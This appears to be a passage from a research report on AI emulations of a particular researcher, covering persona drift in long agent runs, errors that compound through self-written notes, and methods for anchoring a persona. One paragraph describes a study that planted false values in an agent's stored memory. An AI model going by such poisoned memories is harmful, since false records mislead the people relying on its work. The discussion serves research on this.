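For the memo on weak teachers, the base model looks most useful for short texts where the decision theorist's individual reactions matter. It could write twenty initial responses to a published method, or several versions of the next entry in her notebook, so that her colleagues see a range of ideas. The post-trained model should read the literature, run the experiments, check the mathematics and estimate which of the ideas she would take seriously. It could also write the final memo, as long as someone compares the memo with the base model's entries to see whether it leaves out her odder objections.

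This division is an extrapolation from surveys, games and casual conversation. No study found so far compares a base model with its post-trained version on problems new to the researcher they emulate. The nearest work tests imitations of individual scientists. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a benchmark built from the publications of 200 authors, in which a model must pick an author's next paper from ten candidates. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* gives a model a researcher's earlier papers and a new problem, but its standard prompt also tells the model it is "a brilliant researcher", which could easily bring out the Assistant at its most capable rather than the researcher.

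The missing comparison would take little compute with an open pair of base and post-trained models such as Olmo 3 32B. Both models would get the decision theorist's papers and write short reactions to 100 new proposals. The main result would be how often each model agrees with her on the proposals where she disagrees with her field.

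## Drift away from the person over long autonomous runs

Quick reactions to new proposals would show how good an emulation is at the start. But the memo on weak teachers takes a month, during which the emulation's context will fill with notes and results. By the third week, it may no longer reason like the decision theorist, even if it did on the first morning and nobody has changed its prompt.

### What counts as drift

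Persona drift is a change in the persona during a run that the original person's own development would not explain. Suppose the emulation of the decision theorist rejects a training method on day 1 with her usual objection, that the method's guarantee fails against an opponent who knows the method. On day 20 it recommends a method with the same weakness. If nothing in between would have made her drop the objection, the emulation has drifted.

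An emulation that never raised the objection was a poor likeness from the start, and comparing day 1 with day 20 would show no change. A run can therefore be unfaithful throughout without drifting.

The emulation might also have dropped the objection because it proved that no useful method can meet her standard. She would probably have changed her mind too, so this would be legitimate development.

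Finally, the emulation might still reject the method but in flatter prose, in which case only the tone has changed. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) distinguishes changes of style from unacknowledged changes of stance. In its example, an assistant tells a user that the evidence supports a claim, then says "there are debates" after the user objects, although no new evidence has come up. An unexplained change like that in the emulation's research verdicts would worry her colleagues much more than a change of style.

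### Why a persona fades

Most emulations get their persona from material at the start of the context. If that material is 50,000 tokens long and the run adds another 450,000, it ends up as a tenth of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because models attend less to the opening instruction as more text follows it.

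Sometimes the persona description disappears altogether. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic check-ins, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent Paul's description when the session began but not when it resumed, although the conversation was still there. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the description every time. Another 46 tests of the check-ins with the description in place also produced no failures, so the check-ins alone did not cause the problem.

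The fault could go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of the 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the description. This was one agent on one model, but any builder can check for the same fault by logging what the software sends.

A persona can also fade while its description is still in the context window, because the work calls for a different voice. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for over 100 rounds. Some dialogues asked the characters about themselves, and others asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more when they were helping. Their personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no character. None of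 the models had filled its context window. The longest dialogue with Gemini 2.5 Flash used 87,000 of the one million tokens available.

Research gives an emulated decision theorist fewer cues to stay in character than an interview does, because tasks such as fixing an error don't call for that person's voice. The direction of drift may also change with the work, since the emulation both writes code and discusses philosophy. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the view that models talking without a human settle into whatever character their training reinforced most. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models set up as assistants stayed close to that character while coding and writing, and moved far from it in conversations about therapy or philosophy.

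The last likely cause is compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary when the context fills up. A summary of the first week would probably keep the results and the list of open tasks, but it could easily lose a remark that a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing. That remark may have been more characteristic of the person than anything else the emulation wrote that week.

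### What long coding sessions do to an assistant

The largest study of drift during real work is *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It measures drift in the assistant persona and involves no simulated person. An assistant asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat will usually reply that it has no preferences. After a long coding session, it may answer "Python" and explain why, which Ding and colleagues count as drift.

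They collected 57 sessions from people who had worked with coding agents. For the main comparison they used a single session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, and tested 23 models from 10 organisations as follows:

1. Copy a stretch of the session, about 30,000 characters long, leading up to one of 12 points.
2. Give the copy to a model, ask an unrelated question, and then throw the copy away so that the question can't affect the session.
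3. Ask the same model the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.
4. Have Claude Sonnet 4.6 score both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which is which.

The result is a drift gap:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The filler is a control, since a long context might change a model's answers whatever it contains.

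The main results come from five questions about coding and the model itself, such as whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. On these, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, and neither the developer nor training for reasoning predicted which models would drift. A later test on more sessions found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap.

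Drift often began early and then stopped growing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five agent steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. A baseline taken at the end of the first day could therefore miss most of the change, so it is better to record an emulation's answers before it starts work.

Compaction neither reliably reset the persona nor made drift worse. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. This is less reassuring for an emulation, because post-training builds the assistant persona into a model's weights, where a summary can't delete it, while a prompted emulation of the decision theorist depends on details in the context.

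The size of the effect is uncertain. Over the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but other judge models gave averages as low as −0.116, and the combined result from two judges was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed more about which models drifted more. In the main comparison, every model also read a session that Claude had produced, so some may just have picked up Claude's way of talking. Shuffled or unrelated real sessions had about the same effect as the actual one, so it is unlikely that the models were responding to anything they had learned in a particular session, as a person would.

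Ding and colleagues also tested an "anchor", a short exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once into the context. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates a one-line reply to a request for a computer command. The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top score. In a more detailed test on Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect was still present about 100 messages later. The effect of restating the session's original goal wore off.

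Part of the improvement seems to come from any brief, orderly interruption, because similar exchanges about topics like unit conversion raised the average to between 1.90 and 2.16. Giving the anchor's instruction twice without the demonstration worked slightly better than the anchor, with an average of 2.99.

The anchor text states that the model has no preferences, and the test then covers those same preferences. A high score may show little more than that the model follows a recent instruction. In an emulation, this text would work against the persona, so her colleagues would need to give it a reminder about the decision theorist instead, which could create the same illusion. An emulation reminded that she distrusts benchmarks will say that it distrusts them, but it may still use one to choose its next experiment.

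### Agents that rewrite their own description

Some agents keep a file about themselves and edit it as they go. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MICROVERSE* with 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. The agents lived in a simulated desert and needed water to survive. Each had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit. Once an agent had stored enough memories it considered important, it saw both versions and decided whether to revise the copy.

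In nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Self-deception was the most common theme, with 27. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its identity five times in a single run without completing a trade.

Ng and colleagues warn against reading this as characters maturing under hardship, because they had no control group of agents without assigned personas. The vows might have come from the harsh setting, from a prompt that invited agents to compare two versions of themselves, or from the model's post-training. If Claude Haiku writes the same vows without a persona, they aren't evidence about the characters.

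Counting edits can mislead too. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but after the researchers merged rewordings and sorted the rest, they found a net gain of one boundary that protected others. In a separate study of how often agents got to reflect, only 8 of 75 agent histories included any revision. Ng and colleagues also stress that a new line in a profile doesn't show that the agent behaves differently.

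Suppose the decision theorist's emulation keeps such a file, and in the third week it adds that worst-case guarantees matter less than it used to think. Her colleagues could have the same model do the same three weeks of work and keep a file, but without access to her writings. If it records a similar change, the change probably came from the model or the work, and they would need some other reason to think she would have made it. They should also check whether the emulation's later choices changed, since it might record a new view without acting on it.

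### Simulated speakers who became easier to recognise

Merrill and Srivastava's *Point of Order* (2025) is the main counterexample to the idea that drift is inevitable. They simulated real people from recordings of three public bodies: an appeals court in Washington, D.C., a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three open models on the transcripts and had them act out whole meetings. For comparison, they used the same models without fine-tuning, prompted with a description of each speaker and some sample quotations.

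A separate program, trained on what the real people had said, then guessed which speaker each simulated remark was meant to imitate. Merrill and Srivastava measured drift as the change in the share of correct guesses between the first and last tenth of a meeting.

The average change was 12.8 percentage points without fine-tuning and 8.0 with it. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. The biggest differences were in the court hearings. In two versions of the test, recognition of the speakers played by OpenAI's open model fell by 45 and 38 points without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it rose by 13 points in one version and fell by 3 in the other.

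These averages ignore direction, so a speaker who becomes more recognisable also counts as having drifted. This often happened with the fine-tuned models. Their training examples included earlier dialogue, which a simulated meeting lacks at the start, and Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the models improve as the meeting's context comes to resemble those examples. A growing context may therefore help a persona if the model has learned to imitate the person in that kind of context.

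The result doesn't show that an emulation can stay faithful to the person for a month. The software cut the history to 1,024 tokens, so the models were never tested on a long context. A growing history therefore can't explain the drift in the models that weren't fine-tuned. One possible cause is that they imitated their own increasingly generic remarks.

The likeness was also modest. In the main results, the program matched 20% to 33% of the fine-tuned models' remarks to the right speaker, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The program may have relied on speakers' favourite phrases more than on their opinions. Merrill and Srivastava checked whether simulated members voted in line with what they had said earlier in the simulation, but not whether the real members would have voted that way.

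For the decision theorist, the closest equivalent would be to fine-tune a model on her work in progress, such as notebook entries paired with the results she was looking at when she wrote them, instead of on her finished papers.

### Asking the same questions again

Drift is easiest to measure by putting the same questions to an emulation before and during a run. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, do this with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have lists pointing in similar directions. If A₀ is the answer before the run, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into its embedding, then

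drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the first answer is (1, 0) and the later one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the drift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Luo and Laban ask the questions in a separate call with a copy of the conversation, so the answers don't become part of the original.

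Luo and Laban's questions concern the principles behind a persona's decisions, how it copes with stress, and "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" An emulation could answer all of these perfectly even if its research judgment had changed completely. Behavior can also slip quickly. In one of their examples, a model playing a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help in its first message, then asked the adviser in its second, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

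The distance measure also can't distinguish drift from development, and it may rise when only the wording changes. It can miss a reversal, because "I would fund this" and "I would not fund this" are similar sentences. Probes for a researcher should therefore call for decisions, which her colleagues can score without comparing prose.

| Probe | What a changed answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Choose between two short proposals, one with an elegant theorem and one with a messy but realistic experiment | A change in research taste |
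| Find the main problem in an argument that confuses two kinds of uncertainty | The loss of a characteristic objection |
| Divide 20 working days among four projects | A change in priorities that the emulation may not admit to |
| Read notes on three failed attempts and choose the next step | A change in how long it sticks with an idea |

The decision theorist should answer these questions herself before the run. Most should have nothing to do with weak teachers, so that progress on the memo gives the emulation little reason to change its answers. Many should be questions on which she disagrees with her field, because an emulation that falls back on the field average will change its answers to those first. Her colleagues can reuse the questions at every checkpoint if they ask a copy of the emulation and then discard the copy.

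Suppose there are 100 choices on which a researcher disagrees with most of her field. Her emulation matches her on 60 before the run and on 45 after three weeks. The same model without her writings matches her on 35 at the start, and still on 35 with the same three weeks of work in its context. The emulation's lead over the plain model has therefore fallen from 25 to 10. If the emulation still gives the usual answer on 90 out of 100 uncontroversial choices, as it did at the start, it probably hasn't become less capable in general. Repeating each question several times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

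Development is harder to rule out for questions about weak teachers. Suppose the emulation abandons an idea and cites a counterexample from the second week. The decision theorist's colleagues can copy the emulation, replace the counterexample and everything that depends on it in the copy's history with uneventful work of the same length, and ask the question again. If the copy also abandons the idea, the counterexample wasn't needed to change the emulation's mind. If the copy returns to the idea, the counterexample caused the change, and they can ask the decision theorist whether it would have persuaded her.

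## Errors that build up when the emulation works from its own notes

The counterexample might also be a mistake. Suppose that on day 8 the emulation drops a condition from a calculation and writes in its notebook that a strong model always copies its weak teacher's systematic errors. On day 9 it rereads the entry and treats the claim as something the decision theorist has established. By day 12 three more entries rely on the claim, and the emulation has cancelled the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

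In the formula from *DeepConnect*, P(R | Q, C), the context C at the start of the run contains only the decision theorist's own writing. After a day of work, it also contains entries that the emulation wrote in the first person, under her name. The model is then predicting what she would write after entries she never wrote. Errors can build up this way without any persona drift, because most researchers trust their own notes, and even a perfect imitation of her would build on a false entry.

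### How one slip can cost the rest of the run

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert from records of the expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from imperfect copying can grow with the square of the run's length.

When the argument is applied to the emulation, each of the run's T steps is one notebook entry, and an entry is a slip if the decision theorist would have written something materially different. The builders measure the average slip rate, ε, by giving the emulation her real records and comparing its next entry with hers.

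1. Until its first slip, the emulation's notebook looks like one of hers, so the measured rates apply. If the rate at step t is εₜ, the chance that the first slip comes at step t is at most εₜ.
2. After a slip, the notebook contains something she would not have written. The builders never measured the emulation on such notebooks, so in the worst case every later entry is wrong too. A first slip at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, including the slip itself.
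3. The expected loss is therefore at most the sum of εₜ × (T − t + 1) over all steps.
4. No slip costs more than T steps, and the rates εₜ add up to Tε. The expected loss is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

If each slip spoiled only its own entry, the expected loss would be Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, that is half an entry. The worst case, T²ε, is 25 entries, or half the run.

The loss reaches 25 only if all the risk falls on the first step, where the emulation has a 50% chance of going wrong and losing everything. If the risk is 1% at every step, the sum in step 3 is 0.01 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 12.75. The exact figure is lower, 10.9, because the sum also counts errors in runs that have already gone wrong. Research may be closer to the first case, since it often begins with deciding what the question is, and on an unseen problem the emulation has little evidence of how she would decide.

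An error here is any departure from how the original researcher would have worked, even if the resulting note is correct. If the emulation proves something true by a method she would never use, it may later read its own note and treat that method as one of her habits.

### DAgger, and what it would ask of the original

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train an imitator on the expert's own runs. Then they let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

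One test used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. An imitator trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which collected about 1,000 data points per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its runs never showed how to get unstuck. Published papers have the same gap, since they seldom record what the researcher did after two weeks on a bad idea.

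DAgger's guarantee depends on how much loss one wrong step adds if the expert takes over right afterwards. If it adds at most u, the expected loss is roughly uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the run. With u = 3, the 50-entry run loses about 1.5 entries plus the constant. But if even the expert can't repair a wrong step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

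A living original would have to spend a lot of time on these corrections. Twenty rounds of 50 entries would give the decision theorist 1,000 half-finished notebooks to correct. At 15 minutes each, that would take her 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, for an emulation that was supposed to save her a month. She would also learn about weak teachers while doing it, so her later answers would come from someone who had already worked on the problem. It would make more sense to collect her corrections on other problems and hope that her way of recovering from errors carries over to this one.

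### When long runs need not be worse

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory shows that training on the log loss, a common method that language models use, can avoid it. For each action the expert took, the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that action. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The sum of these losses over a run measures how improbable the whole run was under the model.

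Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved the following for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation:

expected loss ≤ 8R × log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

Here R is the most a whole run can be worth, N is the number of candidate imitators, n is the number of complete expert runs in the training data, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T doesn't appear. If every step is worth one point, R = T and the loss grows only linearly with T.

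This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step. The newer proof instead limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If that chance is 2%, the imitator loses at most one step on average in a 50-step run and at most two in a 100-step run. The chance needn't rise with length because longer demonstrations contain more evidence about the expert.

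In experiments with a walking figure and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long runs as on short ones. But they got worse at closing a sequence of brackets in the right order as the sequences grew. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert being more complex to represent when the sequences are longer.

An emulation meets some of the theorem's conditions. It uses the same parameters at every step, and the decision theorist's colleagues could give a finished memo a score with an upper limit. But the theorem also assumes complete expert runs on the same task, and an unseen problem has none. Even where such runs exist, the guarantee can require many of them. With a million candidate imitators and δ = 5%, keeping the loss below 2% of R takes about 7,000 complete runs. A model that has read a great deal of human writing should need far fewer, but the decision theorist has published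 forty papers and no notebooks that show her work from start to finish.

The imitator must also be able to represent the expert. If Byrnes is right that a frozen network can't imitate years of learning, this condition fails for long research runs. Foster and colleagues show that when the best available imitator still makes some errors per step, the total error can again grow with the length of the run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that this growth is avoidable in principle, but that efficient training methods can reduce it only so far. Experts whose choices vary are also harder to copy, and the decision theorist might answer the same question differently on another day.

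So the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the memo on weak teachers. The older bound doesn't show that the memo will fail either, because the emulation may notice its errors and correct them.

### What models do with their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors in a model's history affect its next step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best of those tested on long runs, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

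To separate the effect of mistakes from that of a long context, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then checked accuracy at turn 100. The models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect after a correct history, got worse after a faulty one. One likely cause is that training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

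The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software had removed their reasoning from previous turns. They seem to have stayed accurate by ignoring their own past work, which is possible in a running sum but would defeat the purpose of a research notebook.

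Reasoning models do less well when they have to read the faulty work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and coding, along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On problems from one mathematics contest, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% when it was given a single wrong solution. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points across four contests, and lost nothing on one of them. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still.

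The wrong solutions came from a few chosen models, so the mistakes a model read were often another model's. But GPT-OSS-20B also became steadily less accurate when it revised its own answers over several rounds, while a majority vote among its independent attempts became more accurate.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't solve the problem. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, their new attempts were still structured like the wrong solution. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged a solution to be wrong, it remained much less accurate than when it had no solution to read, though another family of models largely recovered. A full derivation marked "abandoned" in the notebook may therefore still influence what the emulation tries next.

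Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. On the same contest, its accuracy after a wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the original 51.9%. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions.

Some of this influence would be faithful to the original, because people also stay attached to ideas they know are wrong, and the decision theorist's failed attempts would affect her next one. An emulation should be about as susceptible as she is, but no study has compared a model with a particular researcher on this.

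Evidence suggests that agents often have trouble recovering from their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead and compared whole courses of action recovered no matter when the first mistake came. An emulation that plans this way may avoid much of the worst case if it compares the options as the decision theorist would.

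### When the mistake gets into the notes

An agent's notes are usually short conclusions, so a reader can't see the work behind them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that only acts on a false note and one that also writes a new note containing the same error. In the second case, deleting the original note no longer removes the error. The false claim from day 8 has reached that stage once three other entries depend on it.

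*MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in the stored memory of a mid-sized open model during long dialogues. The failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than in a control, and 80% of the false values were still in memory at the end. When the model reviewed its failures without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of them, because the answer did follow from the record.

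Agents also make such errors without anyone planting them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory but failed with memory. A language model that compared the runs traced 52% of the failures to a remembered item that the agent had followed. The item was false in 20% of all the failures. In others it was true but didn't apply to the task, or the agent misused it. The proposed remedy is to link every note to the run it came from, so that the agent can check the evidence before relying on the conclusion. The emulation's entry from day 8 would then link to the full calculation, which shows the missing condition.

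### Waking on the same day

A commenter replying to Wentworth proposed simulating the same day repeatedly, which would also limit how far errors can spread. The simulated researcher would wake up each time with a written record of all previous work but no memory of doing it. More realistically, the starting date would move forward with the real date. The AI would occasionally ask the real researcher questions to check that its predictions are still accurate.

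Each morning the emulation starts again from the decision theorist's writings and a short record. This resets the persona, and the emulation forgets the previous day's false starts unless someone wrote them down.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, tested a similar restart. A small reasoning model had to solve 64 multiplication problems in order. Working continuously, it got 46.9% right overall, but its accuracy had fallen below 5% by the last few problems. In the other versions, the software interrupted the model every 2,048 tokens and let it continue from the question and at most 256 tokens of notes.

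| What the model continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens of its work | 74.0% |
| A summary by an ordinary model, plus its last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary by a model trained for this, plus its last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of its progress, plus its last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

The multiplication problems were independent, so a wrong answer in the notes could do little harm. The experiment therefore shows that a short context helps, but it doesn't measure the harm a false note can do. On competition mathematics, where later steps do depend on earlier ones, a model with 128,000 tokens to think with still scored 10 points higher using the trained summaries than working continuously. Cao and Xie trained the summariser so that the model would take the same next steps from a summary as from the full history. A good summary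 by this standard will preserve any wrong turn in the history.

The benefit of restarting an emulation depends mainly on how many slips get into its notes. Suppose the 50 entries are spread over ten days, five a day, and each entry has a 1% chance of a slip. A slip spoils the rest of that day's entries, and if it gets into the notes, it spoils every later day as well.

| Share of slips that get into the notes | Expected entries lost, out of 50 |
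|---|---|
| All (the same as one continuous run) | 10.9 |
| Half | 6.5 |
| One in ten | 2.5 |
| None | 1.5 |

This calculation assumes that slips are random. If the emulation misunderstands the decision theorist in some consistent way, it will start every day with the same misunderstanding. After ten days the notes may record the same conclusion ten times, which could look like independent confirmation.

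The restart also discards anything she would have learned that her notes can't capture. More detailed notes would preserve some of it but also carry over more mistakes.

Consulting the original seems most useful when the emulation turns the day's work into notes. If she spent half an hour each evening checking the proposed notes, ten days would take five hours of her time, compared with 250 for DAgger. She could strike out the claim from day 8 before anything depended on it. She would need to see the calculation as well as the conclusion, because a false note can look reasonable by itself.

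## Ways to hold an emulation to the person

The emulation may stop judging as the decision theorist would, even if every morning it reads notes she corrected the evening before. Builders can try to prevent this by anchoring, meaning any technique that keeps an emulation close to the original during extended use. The simplest anchors only add text to the prompt. Others change the model's parameters or intervene in its internal activity while it writes.

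### Repeating the description

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average score started between 26 and 28 in every version.

| What the software inserted | Average score after 28 messages | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
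|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | None |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| The whole description again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| A correction of the particular behavior that had slipped | 18.9 | 87% |

Each insertion was included for only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. When the software repeated the whole description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches that included a repeat and fell by 5.2 over the others. Repeating the description only after the persona had measurably drifted worked no better overall than the fixed schedule.

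A separate model wrote the correction by comparing the latest messages with the student's behavior at the start of the same conversation, symptom by symptom. This keeps a persona close to how it started, which helps only if it was a good likeness then. The decision theorist's emulation should instead be compared with her own record. If she nearly always looks for a counterexample before she plans an experiment, and the emulation has planned three experiments without looking for one, the correction can describe that specific difference.

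These results concern tone and visible behavior. Asking a model who it is emulating is a poor way to test whether a reminder worked, because models often describe their persona correctly even after it has faded from their ordinary conversation. A model's choice of problem may be harder to change. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), telling models to act as human participants had little effect on how they chose what to practise. That prompt described people in general, so a detailed description of one researcher might do more.

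### Retrieving the person's work at each step

Unlike a fixed reminder, retrieval can supply material that suits the emulation's current step. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two candidates in a simulated election for mayor. Each candidate's identity was stored as a small network of facts, such as that Bob values modernization. Before every action, a model wrote a search request based on the candidate's current plans and observations, and the software added the matching facts to the prompt.

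After seven simulated hours with GPT-4o mini, the candidates scored 0.58 and 0.60 with retrieval on a quiz about themselves, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 without it, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers. The gain is modest, given that the candidates could look up facts during the quiz. With two of the three models, one candidate's actions also fit her profile better, but the other's improved less consistently. The experiment therefore supports using retrieval to anchor stated identity and known opinions, but only weakly supports using it to anchor behavior.

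For a problem the decision theorist never worked on, the software has to search her writing by something other than topic. If someone labels her passages by the kind of decision they record, such as rejecting a definition or giving up on a proof, the software can search by those labels. She has surely faced two plausible arguments with opposite conclusions, so when two of the emulation's experiments disagree, the software can retrieve a passage that shows how she handled a similar conflict. This would give the emulation an example of her judgment without attributing to her a view on the subject.

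### Training for consistency over many turns

Reinforcement learning can train consistency into the model itself. The model produces many conversations, a judge scores them for consistency, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to simulated patients, students and chat partners. Without this training, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns of advice.

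They defined three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona's description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies, after the first, that contradict no earlier reply.
- Q&A consistency uses a set of questions about the persona. After each turn, a judge infers the answers from the conversation so far, and the score is the share that match the description.

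Before training, the models usually avoided contradicting their earlier lines but were worse at keeping to their description and the beliefs in it. A research notebook could similarly read smoothly from one entry to the next while the views in it gradually changed.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Its consistency score rose by 58.5% for simulated chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and remained high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations achieved less. This is good evidence that training can preserve a described manner and set of opinions. It doesn't show that the simulated people resembled anyone real, because the reward compared them only with a description.

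A model can also learn to write whatever the judge model scores highly. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) found that judge models can score generic phrases as highly as phrases specific to the character, so it gives more weight in training to words that depend on the character's profile. *Character-R1* (2026) adds rewards for reasoning in character, because agents trained only to give plausible replies often break character in unfamiliar situations. An emulated researcher would need something closer to *Character-R1*, with rewards for choosing the decision theorist's actual next step from her unfinished notes.

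Training the same model to get right answers can undo some of this work. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) explains that rewarding only the answer also favors the methods that succeed more often. Suppose an emulation uses the decision theorist's method and the standard method equally often, and they give the right answer 20% and 60% of the time. If training keeps only the right answers, her method's share falls from 50% to 25%.

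### When the original would have changed her mind

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes. This is the main objection to anchoring an emulated researcher. If the emulation proved that no useful method can guarantee success against an informed opponent, the decision theorist herself would probably relax her standard. But a consistency reward would penalise the emulation for making the same change, and the next reminder would restore the old view, so the emulation would appear stable because it couldn't learn from its own proof.

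Builders can reduce the problem by fixing her habits of reasoning and leaving her conclusions open. For example, the emulation would always ask what an informed opponent could do, but it wouldn't have to conclude that only worst-case guarantees matter. The habits have to be specific, since "looks for counterexamples" describes most philosophers. A useful entry might say that she tries the smallest case first and gives up on a definition after two unrelated counterexamples. Even specific habits can change, because she may learn after a month in a new field that small cases mislead.

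Another option is to give old views less weight where they aren't relevant. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, estimate how much each persona attribute matters in the current situation and weight it accordingly while the model writes. They report more consistent speech and more faithful behavior. This makes an anchor less rigid, but it can't help the emulation recognize that a relevant view has become untenable.

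Training could also reward an emulation for changing its views the way the person did. *TRACER* (2026) scores the order and pace of changes in a simulated user's intentions during a conversation, as well as the final intentions. An equivalent for the decision theorist would need dated drafts, notes and correspondence that show how she abandoned earlier ideas.

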